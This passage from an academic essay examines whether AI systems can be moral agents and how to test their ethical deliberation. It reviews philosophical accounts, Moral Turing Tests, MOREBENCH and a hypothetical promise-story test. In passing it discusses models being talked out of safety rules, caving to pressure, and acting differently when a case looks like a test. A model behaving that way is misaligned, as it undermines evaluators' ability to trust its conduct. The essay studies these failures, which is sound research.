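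To endorse its rules, a model must respond differently to good and bad arguments against them. A model that users can talk out of its rules doesn't necessarily meet this requirement. If a user gets round a safety rule with a silly story, the model has given up the rule for no good reason.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Podschwadek leaves open whether an artificial agent would need conscious experience. Véliz argues that it would. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically just like a human but has no experiences. Véliz's *moral zombie* gives to charity, betrays its friends and does everything else a moral agent does, but never feels pain, sympathy or guilt. She thinks we can imagine such a being but can't coherently imagine it *as a moral agent*.

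Her reason is that acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, and valuing requires feeling. To a machine that feels nothing, values could only be "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it steps back for the reason the woman gave. A person doesn't need to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour, but she does need some experience of pleasure and pain.

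Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was a fair description of most systems in 2021, but a user can now change what a language model does by giving it an argument. Véliz could reply that the model isn't really persuaded because it doesn't care about anything, but her case would then depend entirely on her claim about feeling.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that none of the abilities a moral agent needs has to involve experience. People can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular. We also apply a concept of pain to others from the outside, so a being could know that people try to avoid pain, that it changes how they act and that causing it is bad, without knowing how it feels.

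Semler also questions how much our own experience helps us understand others' suffering. We can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Someone who has been sad but never depressed would be wrong to claim that she knows from her sadness what depression is like.

Semler admits that these examples all involve people who have felt *something*. She calls her claim partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents must now explain why a small amount of experience would make such a difference.

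Whether understanding a wrong requires sentience may depend on the kind of wrong. Having felt pain does not seem to help anyone understand why rigging an election is unfair. But cruelty is wrong largely because of how it feels to the victim. A being that knew pain only as something people avoid might know the rule against cruelty but miss the main reason for it. Véliz's argument is strongest for wrongs like this, so a zombie might judge torture poorly even if it judged contracts well.

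Even if a being could have all these abilities without consciousness, it might need consciousness to *use* them. In her thesis, Semler considers whether feelings might be needed to motivate moral action, or to guide it by drawing attention to what matters. She argues that if nothing but feelings could motivate us, everyone would always act for their own pleasure, which most philosophers deny. This doesn't follow, because a father moved by love for his son acts for his son's sake, not for a pleasant feeling. She argues more convincingly that a being without experiences could still desire that others do well, and that this desire could motivate its actions.

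On guidance, she points out that fear and self-interest often lead people astray, and that reasoning and past experience can also guide them. But she doesn't conclude that feelings are unimportant. Guilt makes people easier to trust, and some relationships, such as friendship, may require guilt or other feelings. Some forms of punishment may also require someone who can suffer. Véliz says locking up a robot would only be for show. An agent without experiences might therefore deserve blame but be unable to feel it.

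Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that no algorithm is a moral agent. Two people can both be fully to blame for a robbery, and a company could likewise remain responsible for what its machine did even if the machine was responsible too.

Véliz argues that current AI systems aren't moral agents unless they can feel, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they can. Semler argues that we don't first need to settle whether AI systems can feel, but that existing ones still aren't moral agents because they lack mental states and a proper grasp of moral reasons.

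### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the way language models produce text rules out moral responsibility. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity for *self-attributed action*.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
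4. Systems based on transformers lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and so lack this kind of free will.
5. Therefore, they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise distinguishes deliberately deceiving someone from hurting someone during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment that the person can defend or disown.

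Keshet distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality by comparing a thought with a thermometer reading. A woman who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her, so her intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The woman can also recognize what she does as her own, which Keshet calls self-attributed action.

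Under the third premise, an action is free if the agent acts for reasons and can regard the action as her own, even if it was caused and predictable.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The program then picks one, often at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which might look like choosing. Keshet replies that random selection doesn't make the model the author of its answer, and that the model never deliberates or commits to an answer. The same goes for models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognizing reasons as reasons.

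Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an output a choice, but it doesn't prevent an output from being one either. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the program always pick the most probable token. The question is whether anything in the process that sets the probabilities amounts to weighing reasons.

An obvious reply is that human choices also have a mechanism that involves no choosing when described in its own terms. Philosophers call such processes *sub-personal* because they belong to a person's parts, not to the person. People choose even though no neuron endorses anything, and Hooker and Kim likewise held that one action can have both physical causes and reasons.

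Keshet accepts part of this, allowing that intrinsic intentionality may be physical and that free will may be compatible with determinism. But he says that statistical correlations govern a transformer's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". This contrast is the weak point in his argument, because brains learn correlations too, and a system could respond to reasons by using what it has learned. Defending the contrast would require showing that a model's statistics don't track reasons, which a description of sampling can't do.

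The account of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that models learn by predicting the next token in human-written text, and that sampling plays no part until the model is in use. This is true of the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning a model typically samples its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The sub-personal reply also has limits. It shows only that a language model's mechanism doesn't settle the question, since a roulette wheel has a mechanism too and doesn't choose. Keshet's other evidence is that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People do this too, but they can usually see the conflict when someone points it out, and take a side. Someone could test a model by showing it both statements, asking which it stands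 by, and checking whether its later behaviour fits the answer. A chatbot with no stored memory would do badly on this test across conversations, because it has no record of what it endorsed in earlier ones.

### Who confers the standing?

If moral agency depends on a position in society, even a model that kept its word for years might not be a moral agent. For example, a visitor and a nurse can both tell a patient, for the same good reasons, that she may have another tablet. Only the nurse can authorize it, and nobody could discover this by studying the two speakers alone.

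Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this idea to language models. On this view, making a commitment means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge what you say, impose sanctions and withdraw your right to be believed. Conversations with language models are one-sided because only people judge whether an answer is correct and are responsible for its consequences, and the answer has practical standing only if people take it up. Fenoglio calls the test for commitment "not behavioral but positional", so a model could not pass it by performing well on a benchmark.

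Fleig-Goldstein thinks the right behaviour is enough to show that a machine has a commitment, and Fenoglio denies this no matter how capable the machine becomes. On Fenoglio's view, present systems have no such standing, and people remain responsible for what the systems do. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could change this. A law that called a robot a legal person would presumably not be enough, because people would also have to be able to challenge the robot, and it would have to bear the consequences, for instance by losing permission to make promises on the care home's behalf.

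This account explains why responsibility doesn't pass to a machine just because its answers improve. But societies can be wrong about who has standing. Slave owners often refused to let enslaved people testify or make contracts, but those people were still moral agents. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people held one another to promises, so they belonged to a practice whatever their owners thought.

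That answer creates a difficulty, because a group of machines might also challenge one another's claims and penalize those that broke promises. If a practice can give its members standing without permission from outside, these machines might gain standing without any human agreeing. Objecting that they would only be imitating the practice would make the argument about capacities again, because the objection is a claim about what each machine lacks.

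The accounts differ in the evidence they call for:

| Account | What it requires | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional agency: Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at a chosen level of abstraction | Observed changes of state, with and without a stimulus, and changes in the rules behind them |
| Adhering to norms: Fleig-Goldstein | A commitment, shown by a meta-reflective capacity | The system changes its methods to keep to the norm when its memory or other resources shrink |
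| Moral reasons: Semler | Mental states, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and, for responsibility, moral understanding | Its conduct changes with the morally relevant facts, even when approval and reward do not |
| Endorsement: Podschwadek | The ability to judge moral rules and accept or reject them | It gives up a rule for a good argument and keeps it against a bad one |
| Sentience: Véliz | Some experience of pleasure and pain, which makes valuing possible | Good grounds for thinking that it feels, beyond its saying so |
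| Owned commitments: Keshet | Intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action | Signs that its statements mean something to it, and that it stands by them or disowns them over time |
| Conferred standing: Fenoglio | A position in a practice of mutual challenge and sanction | Facts about institutions, such as who can challenge the system and whether it bears the consequences |

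## What would a test of deliberative ethical capacity need to show?

An experiment could supply evidence that several of these accounts require, because their criteria overlap with *deliberative ethical capacity*, which is the ability to find what matters morally in a case that nobody has sorted in advance, weigh it, revise a principle for good reason, and act on the result. The best-known proposal for testing a machine's morality relies on comparing the machine with a person, so it doesn't measure any part of this ability directly.

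### The Moral Turing Test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a *Moral Turing Test*, which limits the conversation to morality. One attraction was that people could use the test without first settling which ethical standards are correct.

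They also considered a version about conduct, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to spot, and so it would fail. They therefore proposed a *comparative* Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it as the less moral one.

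Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that these tests never get beyond descriptions. A person can correctly say that it was good of X to help Y without ever helping anyone. This is a good objection to the conversational version, but it is weaker against the version about conduct, because there the judge reads about what the machine actually did.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as a test, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning as badly as people often do even if it were capable of better. They would replace the test with *verification*, which requires engineers to build a system whose decisions come from explicit norms that people can inspect. This standard would suit the hospital robots of Bringsjord and colleagues, but not a language model, which contains no list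 of norms to inspect. Verification also shows only that a system follows its norms, which it can do without noticing what matters in a case they don't mention.

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that passing the test is enough to show that an AI acts morally, but that failing it doesn't show the opposite. This allows for a machine that fails because it behaves better than a human would, but it doesn't address a machine that passes for the wrong reasons.

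How much passing a moral Turing test establishes depends on why imitation is thought to matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three readings of Turing's original test. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. Applied to morality, the response-dependence reading would let a system become a moral agent by charming people into treating it as one. The behaviourist reading assumes that being a moral agent is nothing more than acting like one, which Véliz denies.

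The inductive reading is the most useful for designing a test, but it makes a pass only as convincing as the case against other explanations, which are now hard to rule out. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that judges were no better than chance at telling the human from any of three suitably prompted AI systems. A well-read psychopath could also pass a test based on conversation about morality.

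### When people prefer the machine's answer

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested both the original idea and the comparative one. They took ten short scenarios from earlier research, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and somebody wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answers. They also collected the first answer to each scenario from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

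A sample of 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. On average, they judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, fair, rational and trustworthy. They also agreed with those answers more and thought the author was more virtuous and a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven guessed that some of the answers came from a machine.

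The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four-fifths of the participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its better answers made it identifiable.

Style may explain part of the preference. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even after the researchers asked GPT-4 to be brief. When participants described how the answers differed, 70 per cent mentioned length and 70 per cent word choice. Scientific American reports that Terwiesch, a co-author of a later study of AI ethical advice, thinks the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from how the model delivers it.

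Matching the style perfectly would not solve the main problem. A student who has memorized the answer to an exam question can hand in the same page as one who worked it out, so an examiner has to change the question to tell them apart. Participants in this experiment saw only one answer from GPT-4 to each scenario, and the scenario already contained the relevant facts. They could not find out what GPT-4 would have written if the gun had been a toy and the "victim" a friend rehearsing a play.

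### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether AI systems are morally competent. Its central distinction is between *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Co-author Joshua May, who teaches there, thinks that people who credit models with moral expertise have seen only performance. He doesn't believe that current systems are competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

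The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Performance can also fall short of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that a single success or failure on a test doesn't prove whether a system has the capacity being tested.

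Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in measuring competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as the *facsimile problem*, *moral multidimensionality* and *pluralism*.

The facsimile problem is that a model reproducing patterns from its training data can give the same answer as one reasoning about the case. That data probably includes the well-known dilemmas and commentary on them. The remedy is to write new cases, including some that resemble a familiar case but call for a different verdict. *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a Stanford class, gives a promising example. An infertile man's father helps him and his wife have a child, who will be the man's half-brother. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed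 clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. A system that reacted only to the family relationships might condemn both as incest.

Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case, while others are irrelevant. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues would therefore vary both sorts of detail and check that the model responds only to the relevant ones. The size of a change in the text doesn't indicate its moral importance. People think campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners is much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four older models largely treated the two as equally moral.

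Moore and Gottlieb's example is less useful here because its two versions differ in sex, secrecy, consent and the clinic. If a model's verdict changed between them, nobody could tell which difference caused the change.

Pluralism creates two problems. Reasonable people and whole cultures disagree, so a test can't always assume one correct verdict. A single model can also argue from several incompatible moral outlooks, and it may be unclear whether any of them is its own. Haas and colleagues think the first problem may need a worldwide effort to write tests suited to different cultures. Addressing the second requires testing the same model again later to see whether it keeps to the outlook it defended.

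### Reasoning, intentionality and reflection

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what would justify saying that an AI system has an ethics of its own, and not just its designers' ethics. The answer is three capacities that work together:

- *Moral reasoning* is the ability to derive the principles one should live by, as well as to apply principles that somebody else supplies.
- *Moral intentionality* is intending to do what is right because of those principles. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of preprogrammed rules doesn't have it.
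- *Moral reflection* is the ability to examine one's own principles critically and revise them on finding an inconsistency. A military drone that learns from rewards to stop shooting medics has not done this.

Lu defines these capacities by what a system does, and leaves open whether full moral agency also requires consciousness. Lu argues for attributing them to machines by comparing two game-playing programs. Observers explained the chess victories of IBM's Deep Blue by its brute-force search and human-designed scoring. They found it more natural to say that AlphaGo, a later program, understood Go, because it learned for itself and found moves that professionals then studied. Lu thinks a machine that developed moral principles in new cases, and that people could learn from, would deserve a similar description.

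The comparison with Go is incomplete because the final score shows that a surprising move was good, while nothing similar shows that a surprising moral principle is right. Novelty could equally be a sign that the machine has gone wrong, since the robot that burned blasphemous books might also be original.

Lu also says that current language models can't reason morally, because they predict the next token and can't derive the principles they should follow. The first reason describes how the models work, but a test would need to establish whether the second is true. Requiring a system to derive principles from scratch is probably too demanding, since most people learned theirs from parents and teachers. It is more reasonable to require that a system can extend a principle to a case it hasn't encountered before, and can correct the principle.

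Neither of Lu's other capacities would be enough for the guard who never considers that the people in his queue are thirsty.

### A specification

The table breaks deliberative ethical capacity into seven abilities. For each ability, it lists something a tester could observe, another explanation for that observation, and a way to rule out that explanation.

| Ability | Observation needed | Rival explanation | Control |
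|---|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | The system picks out the facts that matter from a long, unsorted record | The wording pointed to them, or the system had memorized the case | New records without moral vocabulary, containing vivid details that don't matter |
| Weighing them | Its verdict shifts as one consideration grows stronger | It applies a fixed ranking of values | Vary the stakes so that each value should sometimes win |
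| Asking for missing facts | It asks for the fact on which the verdict depends | It has a habit of asking questions | Matched cases that already include the fact |
| Revising a principle for good reason | It amends a principle after a sound objection and uses the new version in later cases | It gives in to anyone who pushes | Bad objections, pressed just as hard |
| Holding steady under irrelevant changes | Its verdict survives new names, wording and answer formats | It gives the same verdict to everything | Mix in relevant changes of about the same length |
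| Acting on the conclusion | It does what it judged right, at some cost to its other goals | It recognized a test, or expected a reward | Ordinary tasks with no sign of a test, where acting well earns nothing |
| Stating the reasons that operated | Its verdict changes when the stated reason no longer applies, and not when unmentioned facts change | It made up a plausible story afterwards | Change facts one at a time, including the user's own opinion |

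Researchers have mostly not tested the first and third abilities. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Almost all of them gave the model cases with the relevant features already selected, and only one supplied a raw stream of information. Only three examined whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. Most of the others had the model answer a fixed scenario in a single turn, so it could not ask for more information.

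Weighing values is easy to confuse with ranking them consistently. A system that weighs values has to let a large amount of one outweigh a small amount of another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes transitivity as a test of moral competence. A system that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness should also put honesty above politeness. Failing this test would be a bad sign, but a fixed ranking of values would pass it, even though that ranking would put a trivial point of honesty above saving a friendship.

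A change of mind is also hard to interpret. A model that revises its view of promises when a user points out a forgotten case may have been persuaded, or may just be going along with the user. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses the phrase "directional blindness" for moral judgement that gives way in either direction. A test can control for this by having users press bad arguments just as insistently. If the model gives way to them as often, its revisions are not evidence of reflection.

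The sixth ability is separate because understanding a moral reason doesn't guarantee acting on it, in models or in people. It is also the easiest for a system to fake in a test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, show one way to check for this. They kept each dilemma and each person's demographic identity the same, and either stated the identity or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model had to infer the identity, even when it inferred correctly. They attribute this to explicit labels making a case look like a fairness test. A tester could do the same with promises by placing one among a week of a software agent's routine messages, without using the word "promise".

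### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester writes 160 short stories about promises, each in five versions. In one story, Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour Joe to choir practice at six. At half past five her sister rings and invites her to dinner. The system must say whether Nadia should keep her promise or break it. Each of the other four versions changes one fact.

A test needs to distinguish three kinds of system. A *rule-follower* applies the rule "always keep a promise". An *imitator* has learned that people excuse broken promises in stories containing words like "hospital" and "emergency", and it reacts to those words. A *deliberator* responds to the events described.

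| Version of the story | Rule-follower | Imitator | Deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Instead of the sister, the hospital rings: there is an emergency, and Nadia's small son is there | Keep | Break | Break |
| Instead of the sister, Nadia's mother rings: the boy has just swallowed some of her heart pills | Keep | Keep | Break |
| The sister works in a hospital emergency department | Keep | Break | Keep |
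| The sister is cooking fish, not chicken | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The deliberator's column gives the correct answers. The rule-follower and the imitator each get three of the five versions right, or 60 per cent. That is above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, so a tester who looked only at the percentage might think both had some grasp of promising.

The test can separate them by counting a story as passed only when all five verdicts are right. The rule-follower and the imitator then pass no stories. The coin-tosser passes one in 32 (2⁵), or 5 of the 160 on average. Leaning towards one answer hardly helps. A system that says "break" with probability q passes a story with probability q²(1 − q)³, which is never more than about 3.5 per cent, or between 5 and 6 stories. Even with the best choice of q, a guesser has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 15 or more.

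Real systems also slip, so a tester should not demand a perfect score. Suppose each system departs from its usual answer one time in ten, independently each time. The deliberator then passes 0.9⁵ of the stories, or about 94. The rule-follower and the imitator each pass about one, because they need exactly two slips in the right places to pass a story.

A slightly cleverer rule-follower could judge Nadia's case correctly every time by using the rule "keep a promise unless a child is in danger", so the relevant fact must vary from story to story. Joe might have released Nadia from the promise, he might have obtained it by lying, or there might be no practice that evening. Programmers could add each of these as an exception, so some stories should depend on kinds of facts that no earlier test has used.

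A cleverer imitator, one that reacts to the pills and ignores the sister's job, is harder to rule out. It is responding to the danger to the child rather than just to words. It may have learned to do this by imitating people, but children learn that way too. It might still be predicting what people would say, in which case it would repeat their mistakes. The tester could check for this by using stories that most people judge badly, or by mentioning that the person asking hopes for a particular answer. If the system still follows the facts, it is doing more than predicting approval.

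The answer key relies on the tester's own moral judgement. Few people would dispute that judgement in Nadia's case, but they would in the case of the care home patient with severe memory loss, whom a robot could calm with a promise she will soon forget. In such cases the tester could ask the system for its reasons and check whether its verdicts change when those reasons no longer apply. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than by agreement with people. But a test of structure alone would pass the book-burning robot if that robot was careful and consistent, so a care home would want to check both how well a robot deliberates and whether its conclusions are decent.

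### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A system might get all five verdicts right but explain them wrongly. Suppose it says that Nadia should go home because her son has swallowed pills. If that is its reason, the verdict should change if the boy has only swallowed sweets, but not if the user mentions that he has never liked Joe. If that remark does change the verdict, the user's opinion was among the system's real reasons and the explanation left it out.

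There is some evidence that models' explanations depend on when people ask for them. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the machine ethics research group MINT Lab, describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025), who gave more than fifty language models 640 versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway tram will kill some people unless somebody diverts it towards others. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained a decision afterwards. Models can also fit their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, according to earlier work on "moral mimicry" cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

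The difference between the two kinds of explanation doesn't prove that either is false. A person may have two good reasons for a decision and mention one while making up her mind and the other when defending it. The tester can find out which reason the verdict depends on by removing each in turn. If the verdict stays the same without the duty but changes without the consequence, it depended on the consequence.

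Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they may include considerations that had no effect on the answer or leave out ones that did. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores this written reasoning as well as the answer, though it describes the reasoning as only "partially transparent". The written reasoning therefore needs the same check as an explanation given afterwards. A tester can delete a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

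### Would ordinary people pass?

In Moore and Gottlieb's notes, a student asks whether people could prove their own moral competence if held to the standard proposed for language models. Many probably couldn't. A tired nurse may miss the word "not" in the fortieth story. People also do things they have just called wrong, and give tidy reasons for decisions they made on impulse.

Models' general principles are also a poor guide to their particular judgements. MINT Lab describes work by Nunes and colleagues in which two models' answers to a questionnaire about abstract values accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements of particular cases. The figure for people was higher, but still only 17 to 38 per cent.

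If adults who fail are still moral agents, failing can't show that a machine is not one. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. It adds that the comparison is often unfair because human participants get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. The answer format can matter as much. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle and concluded that a large share of the low scores came from the output format and the framing of the task. A fair test would give people and models the same stories, practice and chance to explain their answers.

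The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. If the nurse gets each verdict right eight times in ten, she passes only 52 of the 160 stories, about a third. But her mistakes are scattered, and she can usually recognise and correct one when somebody points it out. The imitator makes the same mistake whenever the word "hospital" appears. Her 52 passes would be much better evidence of deliberation than the imitator's 60 per cent of correct verdicts.

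The standard depends on the test's purpose. A hospital that lets a system help allocate organs can reasonably demand better deliberation than an average adult's, as it already does from its surgeons. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. If so, an average human score would be a low standard for such work. A test of moral agency should compare systems with the least capable people whom we still treat as responsible, but nobody has measured how capable those people are.

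### What behaviour cannot settle

Suppose a system passed every part of the test. Some of the conditions that Kantians set would still be open, and for different reasons.

Whether an agent acts *from* duty depends on its motive, and Kant thought nobody could establish a motive with certainty from examples. Testers can remove the rewards they know about, as they could for the shopkeeper by making honesty unprofitable, but they can't be sure they have removed them all.

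Researchers can inspect and change a machine's internal states, which they can't do with a shopkeeper. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that moral categories, such as care and fairness, can be read from a model's internal activity, particularly in its middle layers. This shows that the information is present, but researchers would have to intervene to show that the model *uses* it. In Nadia's story, they could find the internal pattern that tracks danger to the boy, suppress it, and see whether the verdict changes from "break" to "keep". They could do the same with any pattern that tracks the user's likely approval. If the verdict depends on the danger and not on the approval, the model is less like the self-interested shopkeeper.

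Such an experiment needs its own controls. Suppressing a pattern may damage the model's ability to follow the story, so researchers should check that it can still answer factual questions about the pills. They should also check that suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength doesn't change the verdict. Even with these controls, the result would cover only the motives researchers thought to look for.

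Jo's condition, that there must be an "I" that wills, is partly open to investigation. Researchers can test whether a system treats an earlier promise as its own, and look for a lasting internal state that connects the promise to what the system does later. They might find that the system only looks up a record that reads "this unit promised". Whether there is an "I" that wills is a further question, and it is not clear what observation would answer it.

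If respect for the moral law has to be a feeling, a system's fluent description of it is weak evidence that the system has it, and Mary's story suggests that examining the system's circuits might not reveal the feeling either. Véliz adds that, in practice, engineers may never build a machine that behaves exactly like a human moral agent, in which case the moral zombie would remain a thought experiment.

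Kant placed freedom outside the world we can observe, so neither the 160 stories nor a complete map of the network could be evidence for or against it.

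## What have tests of AI moral reasoning found?

Researchers have tested several of the seven abilities that make up deliberative ethical capacity, usually one or two at a time. Most studies look at what a model writes about a moral problem, and a few look at what it does. Small changes to the task can change the results a lot, and sometimes models go from doing better than people to doing worse.

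### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, split moral reasoning into five tasks. After reading a short story, a respondent had to:

- list its morally relevant features;
- divide 100 points among them according to their importance;
- explain why each one mattered;
- reach an overall judgement;
- say what further information would help.

Members of the public and six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did these tasks. Another 590 people then read the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

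The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. None of the six models did significantly worse than the public on any task. Four did better at listing relevant features, and three at weighing them. The differences were modest. GPT-4o had the biggest lead at listing features, which implies that its list would beat a human one only about 58 per cent of the time.

The models may have been trained on these stories, and published stories usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that point to what is wrong. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They added answers from professional moral philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

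This time three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude's list of features would beat a human one only about 41 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini did better than the public at saying what information was missing.

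The models seem to have been better at reasoning about relevant features than at finding them. But the second experiment changed several things at once. Its stories were new, with plainer wording and more irrelevant detail, and different people wrote and judged the answers. Giving the models each story with and without the irrelevant detail would have shown how much it mattered.

Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each story with the first answer from each model. This gave the humans an advantage, but it can't explain why the models did worse in the second experiment than in the first, since both experiments used the same rule.

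The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Training in ethics may not help people notice things, or the judges may have been unable to recognise the better answers. In a typical comparison, about 73 per cent of the judges agreed on the winner. If they had chosen at random, the figure would have been a little over 60 per cent, because one answer usually gets more votes by chance.

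The first question also told every respondent that the story contained morally relevant features, because it asked for them. The guard who never considers the thirsty people in his queue might well mention their thirst if asked what mattered morally. All six models are now old, so the study is better evidence that a tidy story can raise a model's score than evidence of what current models can do.

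### Scoring reasoning against experts' criteria

*MOREBENCH* is a much larger test of written reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, an AI advises a person, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked, and in others the AI has to act. Each criterion describes something a good answer should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each answer met.

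The researchers published results for 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for weighing, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9.)

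These scores look less poor compared with human ones. To check the criteria, the researchers asked experts to write good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. The answers averaged 0.53 out of 1. A second group of experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. A good answer can therefore score well below 1, because nobody mentions everything the criteria cover.

The scores also depend on how much reasoning a model writes down. The researchers mainly scored models' reasoning before their final answers, and for commercial models they often had only a summary of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 14 at identifying considerations, satisfying 32 per cent of the criteria. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored final answers to the same 500 dilemmas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13 models. Within several model families, the largest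 model did worse than a smaller one, possibly because the smaller one spelled out more steps.

For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told the models which moral theory to use. The models did best with Kant's ethics (65.9 per cent) and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8 per cent), and less well with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0 per cent). The Kantian result is encouraging for Sanwoolu's proposal that machines should simulate Kantian reasoning, but it shows only that a model can use a theory somebody else has chosen.

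### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar think the original results make models look worse than they are, because the experts wrote lists of considerations while the models wrote answers. They had seven models list considerations for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. The same AI judge then rated how much of each expert's list the model's list covered.

| Model | Coverage of the experts' criteria by the model's own list (%) | Score of its ordinary answer (%) |
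|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar class the first three as frontier models. These models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. Leaving some out may be sensible, since someone asking for advice about a friend's cooking does not want 23 considerations.

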